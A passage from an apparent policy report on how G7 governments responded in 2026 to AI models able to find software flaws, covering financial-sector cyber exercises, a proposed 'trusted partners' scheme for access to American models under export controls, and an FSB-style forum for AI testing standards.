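A bank can therefore ignore the group's advice unless its own supervisor adopts it. But the people who write the advice work for those supervisors and for finance ministries and central banks. If they agree on a good way to handle flaws found by AI, they can apply it at home under national law. This gives the group more influence than its formal powers suggest, though outsiders would have to look in seven countries and the EU to see the effect.

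The group had studied AI before Mythos existed. In a September 2025 statement, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged governments to monitor the technology, work with companies and universities, and address the new risks early. The statement covered generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. The British government published it on its website on 6 October.

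The experts thought AI could help banks detect and respond to attacks faster and more precisely, but could also make attacks more frequent and more harmful, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The law firm A&O Shearman's *G7 Cyber Expert Group issues statement on AI and cybersecurity* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of the benefits and phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, as an example of the risks.

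The experts listed AI's ability to reveal hidden vulnerabilities in a bank's systems as a benefit. Seven months later, the same ability in Mythos frightened regulators. The statement is a reasonable starting point for work on frontier models, and the ministers probably meant it when they wrote in May that the group would build on past work. But the experts wrote it before they could know how good the models would become at finding flaws, or how quickly.

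### The simulated attack of May 2026

On 18 May, the day the ministers met in Paris, the G7 Cyber Expert Group completed a simulation of a large cyberattack on all G7 jurisdictions at once. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, according to the group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026).

It followed a similar exercise in 2024. The organisers used it to test improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that earlier simulations and workshops had suggested. In the Toronto example, these areas would include how the Canadian authorities warn the others and whether all the governments give bank customers the same advice.

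Senior officials praised the exercise. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada (2026), said this kind of work made the members more resilient "both individually and collectively". Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said attacks on financial systems could cross borders and needed a coordinated response. But the group published no results, such as how long a warning took to reach every member or which decisions went badly. Some secrecy is justified to keep weaknesses from attackers, but without results the public has only the organisers' word that the exercise succeeded.

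The group's description of the scenario does not mention AI. The exercise may still have helped officials prepare for an attack that uses a frontier model, since they would have to call the same people and make many of the same decisions. It did not obviously test whether they could make those decisions in hours, or deal with many new flaws at once.

The group also adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often and more regularly. More simulations were therefore already planned before the leaders met at Évian, so the exercises that ministers discussed in October may not have resulted from the summit.

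### The national cybersecurity agencies

The agencies that the leaders encouraged to have further dialogue meet in a different group, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. These national cybersecurity agencies and centres, such as France's ANSSI, look after government systems and critical infrastructure, including power grids and hospitals, while the Cyber Expert Group deals only with finance.

The working group held a plenary meeting on 27 May and then issued a statement in which the agencies reaffirmed that they would continue and strengthen their coordination as cyber threats and new technologies develop quickly (ANSSI, 2026). Three weeks later the leaders encouraged the agencies to keep talking, again supporting work already in progress.

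The agencies' work in 2026 also includes a minimum list of components to be disclosed for AI systems. An AI system contains other people's products, such as a model, the data used to train it and ordinary software libraries, and a bank that buys a customer-service chatbot may not know what is inside. If researchers find a flaw in one of those libraries, a bank with a list can check in minutes whether its chatbot is affected, instead of having to ask the supplier and wait.

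The list is useful for finding weak components inside AI systems, but Mythos raised a different problem. Bank regulators worry mainly that AI systems will find weak components in everything else. A similar list for the payment program in the example would show each bank that it was using the flawed open-source code, but it would not help anyone discover the flaw first. The G7 also cannot oblige a supplier to provide a list.

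The leaders did not explain how the two groups should work together. A flaw in widely used software could affect a bank, a hospital and a ministry at once, so each group would need to know what the other had heard. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that in October the digital ministers considered the option of a high-level expert group, which might connect these lines of work.

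### Bangkok and the planned exercises

In an interview published on 2 July, Katayama said the G7 would discuss standards for defending against AI, according to Adnkronos' *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). She accepted that the United States was at the top of an established hierarchy in AI and hoped to act as a bridge between it and Europe. She also wanted the allies to prepare together for the possibility that attackers would exploit future Chinese models. American export controls could not restrict such models, so banks would need good defences whatever the United States decided about its own companies.

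The finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. They discussed how frontier models affect cyber risks in the financial sector and how to strengthen their collective preparedness, according to the French presidency's communiqué, quoted by the Italian news agency Radiocor. The next day, Katayama said the G7's finance leaders had agreed to hold tabletop exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* (2026).

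In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented emergency together. An organiser might tell them that three banks have stopped making payments and ask whom they would call, then announce an hour later that the attackers have reached a fourth. Such exercises are cheap and good at exposing confusion over who is in charge, but because nobody attacks a real computer, they do not show whether a bank's defences would work.

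The French presidency reported a discussion of exercises, while Katayama reported an agreement to hold them. Radiocor noticed the difference and wrote that the communiqué only partly confirmed an earlier Financial Times report about possible exercises. Katayama was a participant, and her account of the May meeting in Paris had been close to the communiqué, although she left out the words "where appropriate". The ministers probably did agree in principle to hold exercises, but the French communiqué, at least in the part Radiocor quoted, does not commit them to any.

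EconoTimes reported on 17 October that officials had not announced a date. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that finance ministries and central banks would take part, and that private financial firms might join depending on the scenario. According to the site, a representative of Japan's finance ministry said the authorities would use the results to assess their security protocols and update their instructions. InternetUA is a minor source, and these details may have changed since.

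The exercise would be considerably more useful if banks took part, because private companies run most of the systems that an attack would hit. Officials practising alone would have to guess how quickly a bank could install a patch or switch off a program. AI companies could also help by telling the organisers how fast their models write exploits, since an exercise that assumes attackers need a month would not prepare officials for a faster attack.

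### What had come of the request by December

The ministers and governors fulfilled the leaders' request to discuss AI further, at least on cyber risk, in Bangkok within four months. Tech companies, the one group the leaders had added, are not known to have taken part.

The request to the Cyber Expert Group has produced less public work. Its members may be sharing more information than before, but they would do so in confidence, and neither the group nor the ministers have published a figure or an example. The group is not known to have issued any best practices on frontier models, or the map of risks that ministers mentioned in May. When the group described its May exercise, the newest AI paper in its list of recent publications was the September 2025 statement.

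The planned exercises are the most concrete development since the summit. They fit what the leaders wanted, because they could improve information sharing and help identify best practices. But the leaders did not ask for them. The group had already decided in its long-term strategy to hold more simulations, though the summit may have helped bring AI into the scenario.

Work on productivity and jobs is also continuing as before. A G7 working group of central banks is surveying businesses about how they use AI, and ministries and central banks are monitoring how firms expect it to change productivity and employment. In May the ministers wrote that survey results might go into the G7's AI dashboard, which they planned to update and publish in November. They scheduled that update before Évian, so it is not a result of the leaders' request. The surveys can show how widely firms use AI and what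 managers expect from it, but they are weaker evidence of how many jobs it has created or destroyed, since managers' expectations are often wrong.

The cybersecurity agencies are not known to have published anything in response to the leaders' encouragement, which required only more dialogue.

American officials will have much influence over what happens next. The US Treasury already co-chairs the Cyber Expert Group with the Bank of England, and from January 2027 the United States will also chair the meetings of finance ministers and central bank governors. Francis Brooke, a senior Treasury official, said after the May simulation that the department looked forward to deepening practical cooperation through the group.

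## The proposed "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models

Finance ministries and central banks are preparing for attacks that use frontier models, but they cannot give a bank in Europe or Japan an American model to defend itself with. At Évian, allies discussed this problem with American officials, including a proposed "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected allies use advanced American models despite the American restrictions.

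None of the nine texts adopted at Évian mentions the idea, and no government is known to have announced such a scheme by early December 2026. Since the summit, the US government has used letters and private requests to influence who gets the most capable models, one model at a time.

### What diplomats told Reuters

The Financial Times first reported the scheme, and Reuters followed on 16 June with three diplomatic sources of its own. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* that a limited number of partners would be exempt from the ban on foreign users. One source said delegates had discussed this mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the summit's opening dinner. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic and could also relax it.

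A second source said the partners could be countries or companies. The third said no statement was expected the next day, when technology was on the agenda, and none was issued.

The Reuters story of 17 June, carried by iTnews, added that partners would use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. Neither story specified which models the scheme would cover. The American ban applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Reuters referred more broadly to advanced models from companies like Anthropic, which could include future models from OpenAI or Google.

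The reports also did not specify who would choose the partners, what they would have to promise or how they could lose their status. Diplomatic sources told The National that the conversations were "delicate and evolving". Neither Reuters story quotes an American official, so the stories are better evidence that the allies wanted a scheme than that the United States was ready to offer one.

### How a scheme could work under export controls

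Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department before any foreigner could use the two models. The department could have made exceptions for whole countries or for named organisations, as American export rules already do. The Strategic Trade Authorization exception lets exporters send many controlled goods to close allies without applying for a licence each time, and the Validated End-User programme approves particular foreign companies in advance.

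An exception for whole countries would help small banks and hospitals that US officials have never heard of. It would also give access to everyone else in those countries, including criminals, and Anthropic would need a reliable way to check where its users came from, which it did not have in June. Choosing the countries would also be awkward, because a list of G7 members would leave out the Netherlands and Spain, although the EU takes part in the G7.

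A list of organisations is easier to police, but American officials would have to decide whether to include each one. Large companies with offices in Washington would probably be added first.

The United States could also give access only to governments. Germany's cybersecurity agency, for instance, could use a model to examine software that many German banks share and warn the banks about what it found. Macron seemed to want to start with governments. He said the countries' agencies "must first cooperate" so that governments had a smooth relationship on security, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

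A foreign organisation would need permission from the American government and acceptance as a customer by the company that makes the model. Anthropic, for example, vets the organisations that apply for its Mythos models. A foreign bank could lose access if the Commerce Department withdrew its permission or if Anthropic decided that the bank had broken its terms. The bank's own government could complain to both, but it could not restore the bank's access itself.

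The security conditions would probably include a list of approved staff, records of what they did and a ban on sharing access. Some conditions already exist. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a default rule that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. This is a sensible precaution with a model that can write exploits, but a bank's data would include its code and a list of unrepaired flaws, all held by a company abroad. Anthropic plans an alternative that would keep the data on the customer's systems and run automated checks there.

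### A bank gains access and loses it

Suppose a bank in Milan receives permission to use a Mythos model from 1 September 2026. That would leave it two months to meet a European Central Bank deadline. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported in July that banks had until 31 October to fix gaps in their defences against AI-related cyber threats.

Thirty members of the bank's security staff use the model to examine the bank's software. By Friday 9 October they have checked half of the bank's programs, found 60 serious flaws and repaired 40 of them. That day, American officials learn of a new jailbreak and suspend foreign access. If their letter reaches the developer at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, as the June letter did, it is 11:21 pm in Milan.

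The bank loses the model when its access ends, because the model runs on somebody else's computers, whereas a factory that has bought an American machine tool keeps it even if the United States later bans its export. On Monday the bank's staff still have their list of 20 unrepaired flaws and can work through it by hand, but they cannot use the model to check their repairs. Half of the bank's software remains unexamined, and the deadline is less than three weeks away. Attackers with a comparable model from another source can carry on as before.

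The staff could switch to a weaker model that is still available. Weaker models matched Fable 5 when Anthropic repeated the Amazon test, but that test involved routine flaws. The bank wanted a Mythos model for the difficult ones.

American banks could suffer too. Pape reported that the European Central Bank's order covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Another order like the one in June could cut off any of those units that are European companies.

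An agreement between governments could make a withdrawal less damaging, for example by giving partners 30 days' notice or letting them finish repairs they had started. The United States would have a good reason to refuse a fixed notice period, since a month's warning of a serious jailbreak would give attackers a month to use it. But it could still treat vetted defenders differently from the public, as the Commerce Department did in late June when it let named organisations have Mythos 5 back before the public regained Fable 5. The allies could reasonably ask for the same treatment from the first day of any future suspension.

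### What the governments and companies wanted

Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He warned that American AI companies might lose value if their customers' access could be turned off like a light. He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case international cooperation failed. The warning and the promise support each other, because customers who can go elsewhere are more likely to get reliable terms.

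Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to mutual interest. She said at the lunch that European and American companies use each other's technology and that "our financial systems are interconnected". This was probably the allies' best argument. If attackers stop payments at a bank in Milan, banks in New York that are waiting for the money are affected too, so the United States gains something by helping to defend the Italian bank.

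Von der Leyen also described the two sides' strengths as complementary, because the United States has the frontier models and the EU is becoming a leading market for industrial AI. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. In effect, she accepted that the United States would control access and asked it to let the EU in. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted broader access, saying that the technology's potential should be available to all countries, which a scheme for a limited number of partners would not achieve.

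Some diplomatic sources told The National that the United States should set up trusted partners to exchange innovations if it did not want China to catch up with American and European technology. This is less convincing than the argument about banks, because each additional user gives rivals another chance to steal access to a model or learn how it works.

The American case is that a model able to find flaws in other people's software is dangerous until the owners have had time to fix them. In September a senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first and make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This could justify giving American defenders a head start of some weeks, though allies' systems would remain exposed during that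 time, but it does not justify keeping allies out indefinitely.

The companies wanted foreign customers, and a ban on foreign users was a serious matter for Anthropic, which was expanding abroad and preparing to go public. Before the June order, it had announced it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. About 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a public share sale.

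When the government asked OpenAI later in June to limit a new model, the company objected that such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, because these defenders are also its customers, but the people who defend a bank do need good tools.

### Dependence and the case for control

After the summit, *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) described a debate that had moved from safety pledges to questions about who may use the most powerful systems, on what conditions, and whether governments can switch them off. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that the American order showed how losing advanced models could leave Europe or Canada "in an extremely vulnerable position".

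A trusted partners scheme would reduce that vulnerability in the short term but might increase it later. The longer the bank in Milan used an American model, the more it would organise its security around the model. It might hire fewer people who could find flaws by hand, and losing access would do more damage after five years than after five weeks.

The European Commission wants to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology. It has announced plans for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and proposed laws to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries. Critics told Reuters that Europe was still years behind its American rivals. Washington could not cut off access to a European model, but such a model would be of limited use if it missed security flaws that attackers could find with a better one.

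Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said at the lunch that the G7 should make sure it produced the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, a reference to China's position behind the United States. Cohere would benefit from such a policy, but the idea is sound for a customer worried about being cut off, because a fallback only has to be good enough to keep essential work going. The bank in Milan would have to pay for two models, but it could use the American one every day and test a European one every few months so that its staff were ready to switch.

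Controlled access is easiest to justify when a model can do something that no other model can, because restricting it gives defenders time. Once other developers catch up, the restriction mostly deprives allies of a tool that attackers can find elsewhere. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits could hand Chinese companies a victory in foreign sales. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. The tests covered a narrow and fairly easy task, so they do not show that Kimi could replace a Mythos model, but foreign customers with ordinary security work already had a Chinese option.

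The allies' strongest complaint was about how the United States used its control. The June order took effect immediately, and the US government cited national security without publishing a detailed case. Foreign governments had no agreed way to challenge the decision. A scheme with published conditions could keep dangerous models away from criminals and still give a bank some idea of what would cause it to lose access.

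### "Trusted partners" as an American programme

The phrase "trusted partners" soon appeared in official American use, with a meaning unrelated to an agreement among G7 countries. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", who were approved American organisations. On the same day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) said that its new family of models would go first to "a small group of trusted partners", which were companies the US government had accepted as early users.

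OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. The White House cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to limit the release, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the first such request before an American model's launch. About 20 companies got a preview. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described those customers as a small set of American companies.

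The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the models broadly on 9 July. Allied companies waited much longer for models with fewer safeguards and stronger cyber abilities than they did for GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model with strong safeguards.

The government was meanwhile building a more regular process. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the order told national security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify. Developers would then give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many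 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The order calls this framework voluntary and says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way, because the order did not rely on an existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one. But export controls do have a statutory basis, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it would use them against a developer. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this action implicitly threatens every company that receives a "voluntary" request.

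In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to the copy of the report published as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the government now had to approve the partner lists of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. The customer checks for GPT-5.6 looked very much like approval, though the denial may be correct in a narrow legal sense.

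The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The same outlet had earlier described a White House "trusted partner" programme that gives companies advanced models before their public release. Its headline, *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, suggests that companies were unclear about the rules for joining, and a foreign bank that wanted to qualify could not look up the requirements.

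### What allies received after June

| Model | First release | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public, 9 June | Cut off on 12 June and restored on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Selected Glasswing partners, 9 June | Cut off on 12 June; the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing it by 10 September |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies, 26 June | Broad release on 9 July |
| Mythos 5.1 | Certain American organisations, 1 September | Not given to British government testers before release |
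| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations, November | Open to applications, with no stated nationality rule |

The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted the delay. By then, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic had already released a successor, Mythos 5.1, but only to certain American organisations. The agency can study what such models do and warn others about flaws, but its access does not let European banks use the model themselves.

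Britain had better access than most allies. Leading developers had voluntarily let its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine new ones before release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. When asked why, the senior official told Politico, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, though it said it was working with the US government to include more international partners as quickly as possible.

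The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Britain regained its position within about three weeks, but the episode is a poor sign for allies with weaker ties to Washington, because a long record of cooperation had not protected the institute from a private request to two companies.

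Access had become somewhat easier by November. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programme, and the company's page on the model does not restrict applications to Americans. The bank in Milan could apply and might well be approved. But no G7 agreement would protect it from another Friday-night letter, and its access would depend on Anthropic's judgment and the US government's continued consent.

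## The proposed international forum for AI testing standards

Governments could more easily protect allies from sudden suspensions if they agreed beforehand on how to test whether a model is dangerous. At the Évian lunch, leaders and AI executives discussed an international body that could write standards for such tests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that he hoped the standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

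Tests need standards because the result depends heavily on the method. In a hypothetical test, two laboratories ask the same model to write exploits for 100 known flaws. One laboratory allows a single attempt at each flaw and gets 20 working exploits. The other allows ten attempts, lets the model run its own code, and gets 60. A government might allow the model's release if it saw only the first result, but ban it if it saw only the second. A standard would fix the number of attempts and the tools so that a score of 60 meant the same thing in the United States and Japan, though governments would still have to decide whether that score was too high to allow a release.

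### The versions discussed at the lunch

Altman, the first executive to speak, proposed a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. The wording comes from an OpenAI briefing quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Lehane described a forum limited to democratic countries, and Axios reported him as saying that the United States would lead. Standards written only by democracies would be globally accepted only if other countries chose to follow them.

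Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. Amodei's proposal would be closer to an economic and security alliance than to a standards body. One of the two people said Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on the risks of AI in cyber operations and bioterrorism, and on a trade in chips and critical components that excludes China.

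Macron spoke of a platform on which several democracies would agree on common standards, including for cybersecurity. It would serve to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who could threaten security, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). In the remarks that DPA and Politico reported, he did not give the United States a special role.

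Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. An OpenAI official told Semafor about the comparison, and Carney made it publicly in September. Two of CNBC's sources said he also accepted at the lunch that the United States could lead a coalition. His office did not immediately respond to CNBC.

| Proposal | Members | Leader | What it would produce | Could it bind anyone? |
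|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | "Nations"; democracies, according to Lehane | The United States, according to Lehane | Testing standards and impartial analysis | He proposed no means of doing so |
| Amodei and Hassabis's coalition | The United States and its allies | The United States | International rules and standards; for Amodei, also terms for access and trade | Export controls could enforce the trade terms |
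| Macron's platform | Several democracies | Not specified | Common standards, including for cybersecurity | He proposed no means of doing so |
| Carney's comparison | Not specified; the FSB includes China | The United States would be acceptable | Standards, if it followed the FSB | Only through national law, if it followed the FSB |

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing wide support for its own idea. Lehane said there was "a coalescing" around a forum. Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with OpenAI, was less specific, telling the Associated Press that the consensus was "we need something". The participants probably agreed that some kind of body would be useful, but there is little sign that they agreed on its form.

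American support was also uncertain. Trump called the meeting excellent and said that "we have to be very careful" with AI, but he did not endorse a forum in the remarks Axios quoted, and one led by the United States would need clearer support.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999. The G20 replaced it with the FSB in 2009, after the global financial crisis. The FSB's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, including China. EU institutions, the International Monetary Fund and the bodies that write detailed rules for banks and insurers are also members.

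If FSB members noticed that large banks in many countries relied on the same cloud company, a working group might draft a standard requiring every large bank to have a tested plan for operating without its main supplier. The draft would go to the plenary, the meeting of all members, which decides by consensus. If one member firmly objected, the group would have to revise the draft or give up.

After the plenary adopts the standard, nothing changes for banks until national authorities act. Canada's bank supervisor might add the requirement to its own rules, and a bank in Toronto would then have to obey it like any other Canadian rule. Authorities in Germany and Japan would do the same under their own laws.

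Members then check one another's work. The Financial Stability Board's handbook describes two kinds of peer review. A thematic review examines how all members have carried out one standard, and a country review examines one member's financial system in more depth. In the cloud example, a thematic review might show that one country had exempted its three largest banks.

That country would face criticism but no fine. The Financial Stability Board's charter (2012) commits members to implementing international standards and undergoing peer reviews, but its final provisions state that it creates no legal rights or obligations. The *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2022) also describes the Board's decisions as not binding.

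The system works reasonably well because the officials who agree on a standard often apply it at home themselves. They also have a reason to care whether other countries comply, since a badly run bank abroad can harm banks in their own country.

### Whether the comparison fits AI

The FSB does not need legal powers of its own because its members have them. Bank supervisors can demand documents, send inspectors and order a bank to change its practices. Few governments can do this to an AI developer. The EU comes closest, since its AI law requires companies to evaluate their models and inform regulators, as Politico noted.

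The United States matters most because most of the leading developers are American, but its testing arrangements are voluntary. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Brookings pointed out that Trump's June executive order does not directly mention testing, and it is unclear whether the access it offers the government will be used in the center's evaluations. Export controls can stop foreigners from using a model, but they do not give officials a routine right to inspect it. If a forum adopted a testing standard now, American officials would mostly have to ask companies to follow it.

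Hassabis has proposed a body that could fill this gap. On 14 July he called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Bessent had helped develop, also modelled on FINRA.

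Hassabis's FINRA-like body would supervise American developers, and Carney's FSB-like board would bring that body's methods into line with those of other countries, so the two could work together. The board would depend on the American supervisor to carry out its standards where they matter most, and without the board, the allies would simply receive American rules.

The next difficulty is the lack of shared data. Banks report their capital, the money available to absorb losses, under broadly similar definitions, so a supervisor in Ottawa can compare a Canadian bank with a Japanese one. AI developers largely choose their own tests and hold most of the results, and no measure of a model's danger is as widely accepted as a bank's capital ratio. In June, an agreed test could at least have shown whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on the market.

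The common interest is also weaker than in banking. A banking crisis in one large country usually harms the others, so finance officials rarely gain from a rival's instability. With AI, governments that fear cyberattacks also want their own companies to lead, and some of their intelligence services have uses for a model that finds software flaws. A government might therefore support testing in general but resist revealing what its country's best model can do.

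The interests still overlap in places. A flaw in widely used payment software threatens banks everywhere, and in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) treated frontier models as a risk to the whole financial system. Cyber risk is probably the best subject for a first standard, because governments already agree that attacks on banks are harmful and have officials who handle them.

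An AI board would also have to work much faster than the FSB's members usually do. International regulators agreed on Basel III, the main post-crisis rules on bank capital, in 2010, and countries were still implementing parts of it more than a decade later. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. A standard that named particular tests could be out of date before the first peer review, so the board would need to set general requirements and let a technical group replace the tests every few months.

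### Canada's "technology stability board"

Carney returned to the idea in September, as public alarm about AI grew, saying that a global "technology stability" body like the FSB would make sense. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed such a board with G7 counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before release.

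National authorities, not the Financial Stability Board, inspect individual banks and approve their new products. A board that examined each AI model itself would be more like a medicines regulator, and would need expert staff, a great deal of computing power and access to companies' unreleased models.

That access would be hard to get. In September the White House briefly objected even to early testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, so it would probably be more reluctant to give access to a board with many members. Each additional tester adds to the risk that a model, or details of its most dangerous abilities, will leak.

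A board closer to the FSB would write the test and leave national institutes to run it. American officials could test an OpenAI model in Washington and send the scores, but not the model, to Ottawa and Paris. Other members could periodically review how the Americans ran their tests, much as FSB members review one another. They would have to trust the American results, but they would know the method and could ask questions about it.

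Canada has not published a design that settles these matters or named the members, and it has not been eager to call itself the leader. When reporters asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. He said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

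The G7's digital ministers took up international work on frontier models at their October meeting, but the board was not created. On 3 December, Solomon was still arguing that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). No other G7 government appears to have publicly agreed to join.

### Who would control the standards

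Arthur Mensch of Mistral left the lunch wary of American leadership. He told Politico that a company or country could become "unassailable" in foreign markets "by owning the standards and enforcing them". He said American companies tend to ask others to trust them to write standards at home and then export the result.

Standards can favour the companies that help write them. If the forum required 5,000 hours of expert testing before each release, OpenAI could easily pay for it, but a small European company might have to delay or abandon its product. A rule that developers must be able to switch off a dangerous model would suit companies that run their models on their own servers, but would rule out open-weight models, which users can download and keep. Mistral has released many of those.

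Mistral competes with the American companies, so Mensch has a commercial reason to distrust their standards. His argument is still sound, and Lehane's remarks strengthen it. If allies have to accept the standards to keep access to American models, they will find it hard to reject one that harms their own developers.

Without a forum, however, the United States may have even more control. In June it decided alone what counted as too dangerous, and no ally had a formal chance to object. If the forum worked by consensus, as the FSB does, France could block a rule designed around the largest companies. The United States could then ignore the forum, but it would lose the wider acceptance that makes common standards useful to American exporters.

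The rules for drafting standards would matter more than who chairs the forum. Smaller developers would be safer if the forum published its drafts and scaled testing to a model's abilities. They would also benefit if any qualified laboratory could run the tests, since an American laboratory with a monopoly could charge high prices or keep European companies waiting.

### Whether voluntary standards would be enough

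Tom Wheeler argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the leaders should accept the executives' offer, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and companies should have to comply with them. If compliance is voluntary, he writes, the outcome is only a suggestion.

Wheeler's best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. FATF publicly lists countries that don't meet them, and banks elsewhere become reluctant to deal with those countries. He also cites the Basel Committee, which sets capital rules that national regulators enforce. Central bank governors set up the committee in 1974, not G7 leaders after the 2008 crisis as he says, but his point about enforcement holds.

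A blacklist works in finance because almost every country needs foreign banks. The nearest equivalents in AI are customers, chips and computing power. Governments could refuse to buy models that had not passed the agreed tests, or bar them from sensitive sectors such as banking. That would put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, which both want foreign customers. But if the United States did not take part, the other members would be refusing models they had spent June trying to regain access to.

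Wheeler also wants the standards to cover much more than safety tests. His examples include fair access to models and computing power for application developers, and audits of how companies behave. These may be good policies, but they concern competition, on which the American companies and European governments have long disagreed. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia thought standards were the "most realistic" thing the people at the lunch could agree on. Agreement is more plausible on a test of hacking ability than on a rule for how OpenAI must treat its competitors.

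The FSB's experience suggests a compromise in which countries agree on a narrow standard that is not legally binding between them, and each then writes it into national law. Companies would face penalties for violations, and no government would have to accept orders from an international body. The approach would fail if a government with important developers agreed to the standard but passed no law, which is a serious possibility in the United States.

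### Leaving out China

Participants at the lunch discussed China mainly as a competitor. Riparbelli told Politico that the G7 and its allies had to band together to keep autocratic countries from taking the winning position. Amodei's trade proposal excluded China by name, and Macron's platform was for democracies.

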